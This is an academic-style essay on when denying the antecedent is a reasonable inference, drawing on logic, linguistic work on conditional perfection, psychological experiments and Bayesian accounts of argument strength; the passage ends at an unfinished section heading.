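# When denying the antecedent is reasonable

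## The inference and what logic says against it

Denying the antecedent is the inference from "if P then Q" and "not P" to "not Q". For example, a customer knows that a shop stays open late if it is Thursday, notices that it is Tuesday, and concludes that the shop will close at the usual hour. Textbooks count this inference as a formal fallacy, an error that a reader can spot from an argument's form alone. Yet people often draw it, and the customer is quite likely right about the shop. Linguists, psychologists and theorists of argument have all tried to explain how such an inference can be reasonable, starting from the logician's objection.

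### Four inferences from one conditional

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if P then Q", where P is the antecedent and Q is the consequent. The running example is "if a bird is a raven, it is black". Ravens are occasionally white, but we will assume for now that the rule has no exceptions. A second premise, about a particular bird, can affirm or deny either part of the conditional, which makes four inferences.

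| Inference | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | This bird is a raven | It is black | Yes |
| Modus tollens | This bird is not black | It is not a raven | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | This bird is black | It is a raven | No |
| Denying the antecedent | This bird is not a raven | It is not black | No |

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so one case of true premises and a false conclusion is enough to show that a form of argument is invalid. For denying the antecedent, take the premises "if a bird is a raven, it is black" and "this crow is not a raven." Both are true, but the conclusion "this crow is not black" is false. The same example shows that affirming the consequent is invalid, since the crow is black but is not a raven.

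On the standard reading, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy* (Godden and Walton, 2004) traces this reading to the ancient logician Philo of Megara. Read this way, the rule that ravens are black excludes only ravens that are not black. If someone learns that a bird is not black, they can therefore infer by modus tollens that it is not a raven. If they learn only that it is not a raven, the rule allows it to be black or not.

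Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, go through the main alternatives to the standard reading of "if" and find that the two premises do not license the conclusion by themselves on any of them. One alternative treats a conditional as something like a conditional bet, in force only if P turns out true. For example, a bet that a bird is black if it is a raven is off once the bird turns out to be a crow. On this view, the conditional has no bearing on the case once P is denied.

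Nor could logicians simply add the inference to their rules and put up with the occasional crow. Take "if it is both raining and not raining, then it is either raining or not raining", which is true on the standard reading. It is also true that it is not both raining and not raining. Denying the antecedent would then yield that it is neither raining nor not raining, a contradiction from two truths. (Godden and Zenker give the twin of this derivation, for affirming the consequent.)

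Although the form is invalid, some arguments that have it cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. Godden and Walton give the example "if Alfred is Betty's father, Betty is Alfred's daughter". If Alfred is not her father, she is certainly not his daughter. The meanings of "father" and "daughter" guarantee this conclusion, though the form does not. Everyone knows that each half of the conditional is true exactly when the other is, but the conditional states only that the second is true if the first is.

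### The missing premise

The Alfred and Betty example has a second conditional running the other way, which the raven example lacks. There are two ways to write it. For the ravens, the inverse would be "if a bird is not a raven, it is not black". Adding that premise makes the argument from "not a raven" to "not black" plain modus ponens. The converse would be "if a bird is black, it is a raven", and with that premise the same conclusion follows by modus tollens.

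Either addition works because the two are equivalent in standard logic. Both exclude only black birds that are not ravens. The original rule excludes only ravens that are not black, so it implies neither addition. Anyone who asserts the original rule together with its converse or its inverse is claiming that a bird is black if and only if it is a raven.

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle says the mistake arises because people suppose that "the relation of consequence is convertible". Rain makes the ground wet, so when they find wet ground they suppose that it has rained, though somebody may have emptied a bucket. This is affirming the consequent. Aristotle treats denying the antecedent as the same error applied to the opposites of the terms. His example is an argument by Melissus, a philosopher of the fifth century BC: whatever has come to be has a beginning; the universe has not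 come to be; therefore the universe has no beginning. Aristotle replies that the implication runs the other way, and that the first premise implies that a thing without a beginning has not come to be. In an earlier chapter he faults the same argument for assuming the converse, that whatever has a beginning must have come to be. The two diagnoses agree, since the argument relies on the inverse of its first premise, which is logically equivalent to the converse.

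If one more premise makes the argument valid, the speaker may have had that premise in mind. Burke (1994), in *Denying the Antecedent*, argues that this is usually the better reading. In one of his examples, a speaker argues that if capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified, but it doesn't, so it isn't. Burke takes the opening conditional as a preface in which the speaker tells us that the objection is practical and that evidence of deterrence would remove it. On this reading, the argument itself has one stated premise, that capital punishment does not deter murder, and one unstated premise, the inverse of the conditional.

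Godden and Walton answer that the speaker did state the conditional, apparently as a premise, while the only evidence for the inverse is the interpreter's wish to find a good argument. Godden and Zenker, drawing on a 2012 paper by Stone, add that whatever shows the original inference to be bad also shows the added premise to be false. The crow, for example, shows both. Adding the inverse therefore moves the fault from the reasoning to the premises, and it improves the argument only if there are independent grounds for the inverse. Sometimes there are, because hearers often understand "if" as "if and only if", which linguists call conditional perfection, and speakers often expect them to.

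### Must follow, some support, enough support

The charge so far is only that the inference is invalid, which is less serious than the word "fallacy" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry points out that a test of validity alone is too broad, because it condemns good arguments that were never meant to be deductive. A doctor who reasons from symptoms to a disease argues invalidly, and so does anyone who expects the trains to run tomorrow because they ran today. In discussing evidence, the encyclopedia also repeats a joke, attributed to the philosopher Morris Raphael Cohen, that logic textbooks have a part on deduction, which exposes the fallacies, and a part on induction, which endorses them.

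Calling an argument a fallacy conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are, whether the premises make it more probable than it was, and whether they make it probable enough to accept. Godden and Zenker draw much the same distinction between the last two, using "probative" for an argument that gives its conclusion some support and "cogent" for one that gives it enough. How much is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, but a probability of one half is a natural minimum, since below it the conclusion is more likely false than true.

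It is easy to confuse evidence that gives a hypothesis some support with evidence that gives it enough support to justify belief. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, shows that even Carl Hempel, an eminent philosopher of science, did so within a single list of principles. Maher gives the example of a fair coin and the hypothesis that it will land heads a thousand times in a row. If the first toss lands heads, that supports the hypothesis by doubling its probability, but the hypothesis is still far too improbable to believe.

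The raven example shows how much the support from denying the antecedent can vary. If an island has 40 ravens, 20 crows and 40 white gulls, and someone catches a bird at random and reports only that it is not a raven, the chance that the bird is not black rises from 40 in 100 to 40 in 60, or two thirds. The conclusion "it is not black" could still be false, but it is now more likely than not, so it has enough support by the standard of one half. On a second island with 40 ravens, 50 crows and 10 gulls, the same report raises the chance from 10 in 100 to 10 in 60, about 17 percent, which is some support but far from enough by that standard.

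Both premises are true on both islands. A person told only that ravens are black and that this bird is not a raven could not tell which island they were on, and so could not tell how good the inference was. Godden and Zenker's main objection to the inference as stated is that its merit depends on facts the premises leave out. They give examples in which those facts make the inference very weak. In a lottery where six numbers out of 49 must match, a ticket does not win if its first number fails to match. If the first number does match, denying the antecedent gives the conclusion that the ticket wins, but the chance of that has risen only from about 1 in 14 million to about 1 in 1.7 million. Similarly, if someone is president of the United States, they were born an American citizen. But someone who learns that a stranger is not the president learns practically nothing about whether the stranger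 was born a citizen.

### Taking a reason away

If someone offered P as their reason for Q, a correct denial of P takes that reason away. This is true whatever the island, and on any view of what "if" means.

Godden and Walton build their defence of the inference on this. They imagine a proponent, who argues for a claim, and a respondent, who resists it. Suppose the proponent argues that the bird in the hedge is black because it is a raven and ravens are black. The respondent grants that ravens are black but denies that this bird is one. If the respondent concluded that the bird is not black, that would be the textbook fallacy, which Godden and Walton do not excuse. But the respondent may only mean that the proponent has not shown the bird to be black. In that case the reply is a good rebuttal, and it returns the burden of proof to the proponent.

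The proponent's options depend on how the respondent denied P. If the respondent only expressed doubt, the proponent can argue that the bird is a raven. If the respondent proved that it is not, the proponent must give another reason for calling it black, such as having seen its feathers, or give up the claim. A proponent who mentioned the feathers at the outset still has that reason.

An obvious objection is that this defends the phrase "denying the antecedent" but not the inference. The inference concludes "not Q", while the rebuttal concludes only "you have not shown Q", and Godden and Walton themselves say that "if P then Q; not P; therefore not Q" is the wrong way to write down the legitimate use. They also interpret the speaker who said that capital punishment isn't justified as making the milder claim that the reason offered fails to justify it. Some speakers may mean that, but many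 opponents of capital punishment plainly mean that it isn't justified at all. *Denying the Antecedent* (Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald, 2016) examines both the charitable readings and the alleged legitimate uses as challenges to the orthodox view.

Still, the two premises alone support no more than the rebuttal. Godden and Walton say that to get from "this reason fails" to "the claim is false unless this reason holds", the respondent needs a further premise, that no other reason could support the claim. In the bird example, that premise would be that only a raven could be the black thing in the hedge.

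Godden and Zenker also use probability to distinguish losing a reason from learning that P is false. On the first island, 60 birds in 100 are black. A visitor who hears that the captured bird is a raven becomes certain that it is black. If the informant then admits to having guessed, the visitor should return to the original 60 percent. If the visitor instead learns that the bird is definitely not a raven, the figure drops to one third, because that rules out 40 of the black birds. The rebuttal accounts for the return to 60 percent. The further drop reflects evidence against Q, which depends on how the birds on the island happen to be distributed.

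It can therefore be reasonable to infer "not Q" when a speaker who says "if P then Q" also conveys that Q holds only if P does. It can also be reasonable when the facts make Q unlikely without P, whatever the speaker meant.

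## How "if" comes to be understood as "only if"

A parent tells a child, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." The child is likely to conclude that not mowing the lawn means getting no money. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky used this example in 1971, in the paper that made conditional perfection a topic in linguistics. They called the child's conclusion an invited inference, which is one that a sentence leads hearers to draw even though its literal meaning does not entail it. They found the same pattern in predictions ("if John leans out of that window any further, he'll fall") and threats ("if you disturb me tonight, I won't let you go to the movies tomorrow").

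*If . . . (and Only If)* (Nadathur 2013) points out that the parent is less firmly committed to the invited inference than to the words themselves. The parent has lied if the child mows the lawn and gets nothing, but not if the child doesn't mow it and gets five dollars anyway. A speaker can also take the inference back without contradiction, for example by offering a cookie in return for coffee and then adding that tea would do as well. Both features are typical of an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys by choosing to say one thing and not another. But if perfection is an implicature, hearers should be able to work it out, and researchers have found it surprisingly hard to say how.

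### Conditionals that nobody perfects

Critics soon produced conditionals that invite no such inference. Boër and Lycan (1973) gave "If John quits, he will be replaced", which does not suggest that John won't be replaced if he is fired. Lilje (1972) gave "If this cactus grows native to Idaho, then it's not an Astrophytum", and no one would conclude that a cactus from anywhere else is an Astrophytum.

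Lilje also doubted the lawn example, because a child who wanted five dollars but hated mowing could sensibly ask about cleaning the garage instead. In *Conditional Strengthening*, von Fintel (2001) agrees and adds the case of a rich aunt who offers a C-average student five dollars if he gets a B on his next history test. If her "if" meant "if and only if", an A would not earn him the money.

Still, neither the student who gets another C nor the child who stays on the sofa can count on getting anything. Von Fintel thinks hearers reliably draw this weaker conclusion, that Q is not guaranteed. The conclusion holds even for John, since the speaker leaves open whether he will be replaced.

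### Which stronger statement did the speaker avoid?

The usual way to derive an implicature is to compare what the speaker said with a stronger statement they could have made. John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in the nineteenth century. If someone says "I saw some of your children today", the hearer infers that the speaker did not see them all, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. Strictly, the hearer may conclude only that the speaker does not believe the stronger statement. If the speaker can also be expected to know whether that statement is true, the hearer may conclude that it is false.

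For conditionals, it is hard to say what the stronger statement is. One candidate is "Q no matter what". Suppose "if P then Q" means that Q holds in every relevant situation where P does. Then "Q no matter what" means that Q holds in every relevant situation, and denying it means that Q fails in at least one. P must be false in that situation, since Q never fails when P holds. But denying the antecedent requires Q to fail in every relevant situation without P. If the parent would pay only for mowing or for washing the car, the money is not free, but a child who doesn't mow may still earn it. This comparison therefore supports only von Fintel's weaker conclusion. He argues that Laurence Horn, who discussed the same comparison in 2000, was wrong to think that it produced perfection.

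Johan van der Auwera (1997) proposed a different comparison, with a scale of longer and longer statements:

- if P, Q
- if P, Q and if R, Q
- if P, Q and if R, Q and if S, Q

Each statement in the list entails the ones above it. A speaker who stops at the first line implies that the longer ones are false, so neither R nor S nor anything else is enough for Q. P is then the only way to get Q, which is conditional perfection.

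Horn objected that hearers never seem to think about R and S in particular. He also pointed out that the stronger statements are longer, so the speaker may have left them out merely to be brief. And he thought the method would also predict implications that speakers don't make. For example, someone who says that Bill is corrupt could have said that Bill and Newt are corrupt, but hasn't implied that Newt is honest.

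Von Fintel answers with an idea from Benoît de Cornulier (1983), whose example is a notice that people may take a certain seat if they are disabled or older than 70. Passengers assume that the notice would include any other condition, without running through a list of possible ones. Brevity is a poor reason to leave out information people need, and readers can't ask a notice a follow-up question. Similarly, we could infer that Newt is honest if the speaker had been asked to name all the corrupt politicians in the room. Whether "if" is understood as "only if" therefore depends on whether the speaker is expected to mention every condition.

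### The question behind the conditional

Von Fintel suggests that speakers are expected to mention every condition when they answer a question that asks for them all. He takes this idea from work by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof (1984) on exhaustive answers, which hearers take to list everything the question asked for. If someone asks who left the party early and hears "Robin and Hilary", they assume that nobody else did. In the same way, hearers naturally take "if there is vegetarian food" as a complete answer to the question of when Robin will come to a party.

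Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, set out the route from a complete answer to "only if":

1. If P is the complete answer to "what are all the ways in which Q could come about?", the speaker was not in a position to say "if D, Q" for any competing condition D.
2. If the speaker knows which of these other conditionals are true, they must all be false.
3. If they are all false, then Q will not come about without P.

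The last step has a gap. "If you wash the car, I'll give you five dollars" is false if there is even one relevant case where washing the car earns nothing, so it can be false even if washing the car sometimes earns the money. Cariani and Rips describe two ways to close the gap. One is to allow competing conditions so detailed that each describes a single situation. Ruling them out one by one then removes Q from every situation without P. The other, which they prefer, is to assume that "if D, not Q" is true whenever "if D, Q" is false, and that the competing conditions together cover every relevant possibility. The first of these assumptions fits ordinary speech fairly well, since someone who denies that washing the car will earn the child five dollars normally means that it won't.

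The account also requires the speaker to know of any other conditions. Von Fintel suggests that a speaker who answers with no sign of doubt thereby claims to know the whole answer. A hearer with reason to doubt that claim should conclude only that the speaker knows of no other way.

This account has the advantage of explaining the counterexamples. Whether a conditional conveys "only if" depends on the question it answers, which people often leave unspoken.

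| Question | Answer | Does it convey "only if"? |
|---|---|---|
| Under which conditions will Robin come? | If there is vegetarian food, Robin will come. | Yes |
| Will the TV work if it is humid? | Yes, it will work if it is humid. | No; the question was whether P is enough |
| What follows from John's being in Amherst today? | If he is in Amherst, he'll be home late tonight. | No; the question was about the effects of P |
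| How can I earn five dollars? | If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars. | No; one way is all the child needs |

The inference can also be good within limits. Someone asks, "Will you be upset if I call you at home tonight?" and is told, "I will be upset if you call me after midnight." The caller can infer that ten o'clock is not too late to call. But the answer was only about when to call, so the other person could still be upset by something else, such as an insult.

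Moldovan (2009), in *Pragmatic Considerations in the Interpretation of Denying the Antecedent*, gives a similar case. A bus driver tells a child that she may use a certain seat if she is disabled. The driver knows that people over 70 may sit there too, but has no reason to mention it to a child. Disability is the only condition this child could meet, so if she is not disabled, she may conclude that she cannot use the seat. Denying the antecedent is reasonable as long as P is necessary for Q in the cases still open, even if it is not necessary in general.

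### Testing the account

Farr (2011) tried to test whether people understand "if" differently depending on the question being answered. In the test story, a seafood stall sells eels and pikes for 2.50 euros each. One employee asks another either "What happens if I sell an eel?" or "When do I get 2.50 euros?", and the reply is always "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros." Participants were less inclined to call this a sufficient answer to the second question than to the first, which Farr took as a sign that they had understood it as "only if you sell an eel". Cariani and Rips object that participants already knew about the pike, so they could see that the answer was incomplete however they understood "if".

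Cariani and Rips tested the inference directly. In one of their 16 stories, John has taken a test on chapters 4 to 6, and Mary says, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." To test denying the antecedent, they told participants to assume that John did not understand Chapter 5 and asked whether Mary's statement then implied that he did not do well. Other versions tested the other three inferences. Cariani and Rips avoided promises and threats, as well as conditionals like "if the butter is heated, then it melts", where people already believe that there is hardly any other way for the result to happen. Each of the seven experiments had 32 or 33 college students, who judged 16 stories apiece.

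If von Fintel is right, a question about how John could do well should make students more willing to deny the antecedent and to affirm the consequent. It should hardly affect modus ponens and modus tollens, which are valid either way.

In the simplest experiment, Mary either answered the question "Did John do well on the test?" or spoke without being asked. The question made no detectable difference to how often students accepted denying the antecedent. Those who saw the question accepted it on about half of the trials.

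The next experiment replaced this with "What are all the ways John could manage to do well on the test?" The comparison group read "What are all the things that could happen in case John understood Chapter 5?" Again, the groups did not differ significantly. Students may have been skipping the question, so another experiment made them recall it after each story. They picked the wrong question on 9 to 18 percent of trials, depending on the condition, but discarding those trials did not produce a significant difference.

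Having Mary say outright that her answer was complete did work. When she added "That is the ONLY way John could have done well on the test", or began with "Here are ALL of them", students became much more willing to draw both of the usually invalid inferences.

Telling participants that Mary knew all the ways and was willing to share them was not enough. Acceptance of denying the antecedent rose slightly, but the rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and acceptance of affirming the consequent did not rise. Cariani and Rips had counted the first rise as significant (p = 0.02) in an earlier draft that used a simpler statistical model. In a last experiment, they asked participants whether Mary intended to convey that if John did not understand Chapter 5, he did not do well. The question about all the ways did not increase agreement with that either.

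These results suggest that students did not assume the answer was complete, since those who were told it was complete had no trouble inferring "only if". In a follow-up, Cariani and Rips asked whether Mary's response had mentioned all the ways. Students said yes on only 14.5 percent of trials, even though the story said that she knew them all and was willing to tell.

Most of the stories named the alternatives, unlike the example about the test, which a student could do well on for many reasons. In one, somebody has put either Easy-gro or Bloom-builder on the plants, and Mary says that if it was Easy-gro, the plants grew quickly. Students in the first experiment accepted denying the antecedent on 48 percent of trials with stories like this and 50 percent with the open-ended ones. This is only weak evidence that open-ended stories don't explain the result, because the experiment wasn't designed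 for that comparison. The experiments were also small. With 32 students, each combination of question and inference got 64 answers, and a modest effect of the question could easily have gone unnoticed.

Even so, the results count against the idea that asking for every condition is normally enough to produce perfection. If students took Mary's answer as complete only about one time in seven, it is also hard to see why they accepted denying the antecedent about half the time. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the acceptance had another source. Some of it may be plain error. People may also understand "if" in the ordinary one-way sense until they meet the second premise. Being told that John did not understand Chapter 5 is odd if nothing follows from it, and they may then reinterpret the conditional so that something does. Accepting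 the inference therefore does not prove that people regularly perfect conditionals when they hear them.

### Promises and threats

The evidence for perfection is better when the speaker is trying to influence what someone does. Cariani and Rips cite Fillenbaum (1975), who found that people more readily infer "if not P, not Q" from promises and threats than from other conditionals. Newstead and colleagues (1997) found that people also more readily deny the antecedent and affirm the consequent when the conditional is a promise or threat.

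Zevakhina and Prigorkina, in *The role of negation, clause order and face*, repeated the comparison in Russian with 68 people. Participants were given conditionals such as "If you water my flowers, I will give you the pies" and asked whether one could infer that without watering there would be no pies. They said yes 76 percent of the time across all kinds of conditional, and more often for promises and threats than for statements about causes, times or general facts. Putting the "if" clause first or last made no significant difference. The overall figure is much higher than the one for Mary's remarks about John, but people may agree more readily that one can infer something than that a statement implies it.

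The difference probably arises because a promise or threat would be pointless if the speaker planned to carry it out regardless. A parent who meant to pay in any case would have no reason to offer the money as an incentive, and a teacher who says "if you continue to disrupt the class, you'll have to leave the room" presumably does not plan to send out the quiet pupils too. Hearers can work this out from what the speaker wants, without assuming that the speaker has listed every condition.

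But they can still work out only so much. The lawn offer is a promise, and Lilje's child could reasonably ask about cleaning the garage instead. The parent's purpose only rules out paying for nothing. "No five dollars" is a good conclusion if the child neither mows the lawn nor offers to do anything else, but it is much less safe if the child has spent the afternoon cleaning the garage, even though the lawn is unmown in both cases.

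### Can the interpreter supply "only if"?

This is relevant to Burke's defence of the speaker who rejects capital punishment because it does not deter murder. Burke insists that supplying the unstated inverse requires no special charity. His "principle of fairness" is only that an interpreter should not prefer the fallacious reading unless the evidence favours it.

Burke also offers some evidence about how people write. In "If A, then B. But not A. So, not B", the conditional could be a premise or a preface. Replacing "But" with "And" makes the conditional look much more like a premise, but it also sounds unnatural. Burke searched 81 books and numerous articles and found nine real passages cited as examples of denying the antecedent. None of the nine clearly marked the conditional as a premise.

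Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald reply that textbook examples are a biased sample. Textbooks favour passages that already resemble the logical form, where a writer would be most likely to notice the mistake. Elsewhere, people can commit themselves to a conditional without using the word "if". They also cite a real example, in which Bertrand Russell attacks the argument that we must believe in God because otherwise we shall not behave well. Russell objected that many of the worst men in history, such as Henry VIII, were believers. But a wicked believer is not a counterexample to the claim that unbelievers behave badly. He would be one only if that claim implied its inverse, that believers behave well.

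Moldovan thinks a better reason than fairness for adding the unstated premise is that the speaker may actually have conveyed it. In his example, a child asks to play basketball and her father answers, "If you finish your homework you are allowed to play basketball." She later tells a friend that she won't finish it and so can't play. Her father knew what she wanted, so if tidying her room would also have been enough, he could have been expected to say so. The "only if" was therefore part of his message, and adding it as a premise makes her argument valid.

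The same defence does not work for someone who says the streets are wet if it has rained and then concludes from the lack of rain that they are dry. Everyone knows about burst pipes and street cleaning, and knows that the speaker knows, so the speaker cannot be conveying that rain is the only cause.

Jonathan Adler raised a different worry in 1994, about a very similar child. Perhaps the child does mean "if and only if", but only because she wrongly thinks that any conditional can be reversed. Then she has still committed the fallacy, but before she spoke. Moldovan answers that what an utterance conveys depends on what a rational hearer could work out from it, whatever the child was thinking. That seems right about the argument, but the child could still have reached a valid argument through muddled reasoning.

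Conveying a premise does not make it true. Stone quotes Adler's remark that it is "no genuine improvement" to make an argument valid by adding an unsupported assumption. For example, the premise Burke supplies is false if retribution can justify capital punishment.

The father decides who plays basketball, so when he conveys "only if you finish your homework", that is good evidence that the condition is necessary. By contrast, a speaker who conveys that only deterrence could justify capital punishment has told us what they think, but still needs to argue against retribution.

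## When the absence of P makes Q less probable

The absence of P can be evidence against Q even if nobody has conveyed "only if". A driver who finds that the car's battery is fine has some reason to expect the car to start. The strength of that reason depends on how often cars with good batteries fail to start.

### What follows from an average

P is either true or false, so the probability of Q is an average of its probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

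Pr(Q) = Pr(Q | P) × Pr(P) + Pr(Q | not-P) × Pr(not-P)

Pr(Q | P) is the probability of Q given P. If P is neither certain nor impossible, Pr(Q) is a weighted average of Pr(Q | P) and Pr(Q | not-P), so it lies between them when they differ. The absence of P therefore makes Q less probable exactly when the presence of P makes Q more probable.

If the rule "if P then Q" has no exceptions, Pr(Q | P) is 1. Unless Q was already certain, P then raises the probability of Q, so not-P gives some support to not-Q. This is why "not a raven" raised the probability of "not black" on both islands, though by much more on one than on the other.

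The equation also gives the size of the effect. Learning not-P lowers the probability of Q by the amount that learning P would have raised it, multiplied by Pr(P)/Pr(not-P). If P was already very improbable, learning not-P changes the probability of Q very little. This is why learning that a stranger isn't president helped so little in the earlier example.

Most everyday rules have exceptions. Let e be the exception rate, Pr(not-Q | P), and let r be Pr(Q | not-P), the rate at which Q occurs without P. Suppose a colleague is on time 90 percent of the time when she takes the bus, so e is 0.1. Otherwise she takes the train and is on time 95 percent of the time, so r is 0.95. "If she takes the bus, she'll be on time" is reasonable to say, but learning that she didn't take the bus makes it more likely that she will be on time. In general, not-P supports not-Q only if r is smaller than 1 − e.

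### Counting the other routes

Once we know that P is false, the probability of not-Q is 1 − r, which is the strength of the inference. The exception rate doesn't affect this strength, because how reliably P leads to Q makes no difference when P is false. The strength depends only on how likely Q is to come about in some other way.

One of Godden and Zenker's examples is "if its battery is dead, the car won't start". They note that the merit of denying the antecedent here depends on the car's general condition. Suppose two cars each have a 30 percent chance of a dead battery. With a dead battery, each fails to start 90 percent of the time, since the owner can sometimes start it by rolling it downhill. The first car is well kept and has only three other possible faults, each with a probability of 1 percent. The second is a wreck with ten other possible faults, each with a probability of 10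 percent. These faults are independent, and any one of them will stop a car with a good battery from starting.

For each car, r is the probability of at least one such fault. It is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03, for the well-kept car and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, for the wreck. Before anyone tests the battery, the probability that the well-kept car won't start is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7, or about 0.29, so it has a 0.71 chance of starting. If the battery turns out to be good, that chance rises to 0.97. The same result raises the wreck's chance only from 0.27 to 0.35. The table adds two cars in between.

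| Other possible faults | r | Chance of starting before the test | Chance of starting if the battery is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, each with probability 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 10, each with probability 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 3, each with probability 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 10, each with probability 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The inference can fail even if no other route to Q is likely on its own. Seventy possible faults with a probability of 0.01 each would bring the car's chance of starting below one half. A driver who considers the faults one at a time and dismisses each as improbable could easily miss this.

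The value of r also depends on what else the driver knows. If the fuel gauge is on empty, r is close to 1 even if the car is well maintained. Similarly, the child who had cleaned the garage had given the parent another reason to pay.

A strong inference may still barely raise the probability of its conclusion. An example is the argument "If a meteorite hits the office, tomorrow's meeting will be cancelled; no meteorite will hit the office; so the meeting will go ahead." The conclusion is probable, but it was about as probable before the argument was given. In *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, Godden and Zenker (2016) call the conclusion's resulting probability "strength" and the change in its probability "force".

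### Stronger than modus ponens

Modus ponens, the valid inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q, gives its conclusion a probability of 1 − e when the rule has exceptions, and denying the antecedent gives its conclusion a probability of 1 − r. The invalid inference is stronger whenever r is less than e. For the well-kept car, modus ponens is stronger, because "the battery is good, so it will start" has a strength of 0.97 and "the battery is dead, so it won't start" has a strength of 0.90. Denying the antecedent can be stronger for matches, because a struck match may well be too damp to light, but an unstruck match almost never lights. Godden and Zenker say that Hahn and Oaksford (2012), in *Rational argument*, describe the probabilities for which denying the antecedent has this advantage.

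Stone (2012) gives an example in which the two inferences are equally strong. Two of the nine riders on a cycling team are using banned drugs. A test detects 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean riders, so e and r are both 0.05. "He is using drugs, so he will test positive" and "he is clean, so he will test negative" both have a strength of 0.95. The second inference also has force, because a rider picked at random has only a 75 percent chance of testing negative.

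If an invalid inference can do this well, what is validity worth outside mathematics? Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, answer that validity makes an argument reliable when its premises are uncertain. They assume that people who learn something new change their other beliefs as little as possible. If both premises of denying the antecedent become certain, the probability of not-Q becomes 1 − r, as above. The interesting case is when the rule becomes certain but not-P only becomes more probable.

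Suppose the owner of the wreck learns that this model never starts with a dead battery, even if it rolls downhill. The owner then sees that the headlights are fairly bright, which lowers the probability of a dead battery from 0.30 to 0.25. The evidence for both premises is now better, but the chance that the car will start has fallen from 27.4 to 26.2 percent. The news about the model removed the 3 percent chance that the battery was dead and the car would start anyway. The headlights made a good battery 5 percentage points more likely, but this added less than 2 points to the chance of starting, because the wreck starts only about a third of the time even with a good battery. Eva and Hartmann show that, in general, not-Q becomes more probable only if the fall in Pr(P), multiplied by 1 − r, is greater than the original Pr(P) multiplied by e. The well-kept car meets this condition, and the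 same two pieces of news would raise its chance of starting from 70.9 to 72.8 percent.

The premises of denying the antecedent can have opposite effects on the probability of Q. Learning that P is absent lowers it, but learning that P always leads to Q, taken alone, raises it. This cannot happen with modus ponens if the rule becomes certain, because any increase in the probability of P then makes Q more probable too. It can happen if the rule only becomes more reliable. Suppose someone expected the colleague to take the train, then learns that she took the bus and that the bus gets her there on time 92 percent of the time rather than 90. If the train is more reliable than that, they should be less confident that she will be on time.

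Tod (2026), in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*, prefers to treat validity and persuasiveness as separate dimensions of strength. Her example "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" is valid but would persuade nobody. The inference about the well-kept car is invalid, but it gives a good reason to expect the car to start.

### One form, many strengths

The comparison of the two cars is an example of a more general, Bayesian approach to fallacies. On this approach, probabilities are degrees of belief, and an argument is good to the extent that its premises should raise someone's belief in its conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that this explains why the same form of argument can be reasonable in one case and absurd in another.

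They discuss arguments from ignorance, such as "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed". Suppose the drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and the tests wrongly flag 5 percent of safe drugs as toxic. If the tests detect 90 percent of toxic drugs, a negative result makes it about 90 percent likely that the drug is safe. If they detect only 10 percent, the figure is 51 percent, and we have learned almost nothing. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has much the same form. It is a terrible argument because we have no good test for ghosts and little reason to believe in them in the first place.

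*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) reports experiments on whether people's judgments respond to the factors in this account. The experiments tested arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes, so they are not direct evidence about denying the antecedent. But the principle that an argument's form does not settle its strength still applies, and when someone denies the antecedent, the content affects the argument's strength through r.

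### The dispute over inductive strength

Stone holds that denying the antecedent is inductively strong, meaning that its premises, if true, make its conclusion probable. He uses a textbook example: if Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony; he did not embezzle them; therefore he is not guilty of a felony. An opponent could reply that Carl might still be guilty of a felony, such as selling drugs in the next county. Stone calls such replies "easy but irrelevant", because Carl probably hasn't committed any other felony.

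He is right that merely naming a possibility doesn't make it likely. But Godden and Zenker reply that the argument depends on an unstated probability, r, that Carl has committed another felony. It is safe to assume that r is low for most college employees, but not for one whom the police are already investigating for tax fraud, even though the same two premises may be true of him.

Stone also appeals to the way evidence accumulates. Suppose a voter thinks that Smith would be a good governor because he is honest, is responsible with money and has a record of public service. If Smith turns out to be dishonest, the voter has less reason to think he would be good. Stone concludes that the voter should probably accept that he wouldn't be. That doesn't follow, since the voter's confidence might drop only from 95 to 70 percent.

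Godden and Zenker also doubt that not-P must support not-Q even slightly, because they say this depends on suitable probabilities. But they have already supposed, for the sake of argument, that P raises the probability of Q. As long as P was neither certain nor impossible, it follows that not-P gives some support to not-Q. Their doubt is justified only for conditionals like the one about the bus, where P does not raise the probability of Q.

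Their point about enough support is still correct. Not-Q is more likely than Q only if r is below one half, and neither the rule nor the fact that P supports Q implies that it is. In their lottery example, matching the first number makes a ticket about eight times as likely to win, but the ticket will still almost certainly lose.

Godden and Zenker object that assuming an r below one half amounts to assuming Stone's conclusion. On its own, this objection is unfair, because every argument from evidence requires its conclusion to be probable given that evidence. A doctor who infers a disease from its symptoms must also assume that most people with those symptoms have it. A better objection is that asserting "if P then Q" commits the speaker to a low exception rate, which is all modus ponens requires, but the literal meaning of the conditional doesn't commit the speaker to anything about r.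 Zenker, in *Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014), similarly finds that when an opponent uses the inference in a debate, its success depends on commitments that have to be reconstructed for the proponent.

### A shortcut and its cost

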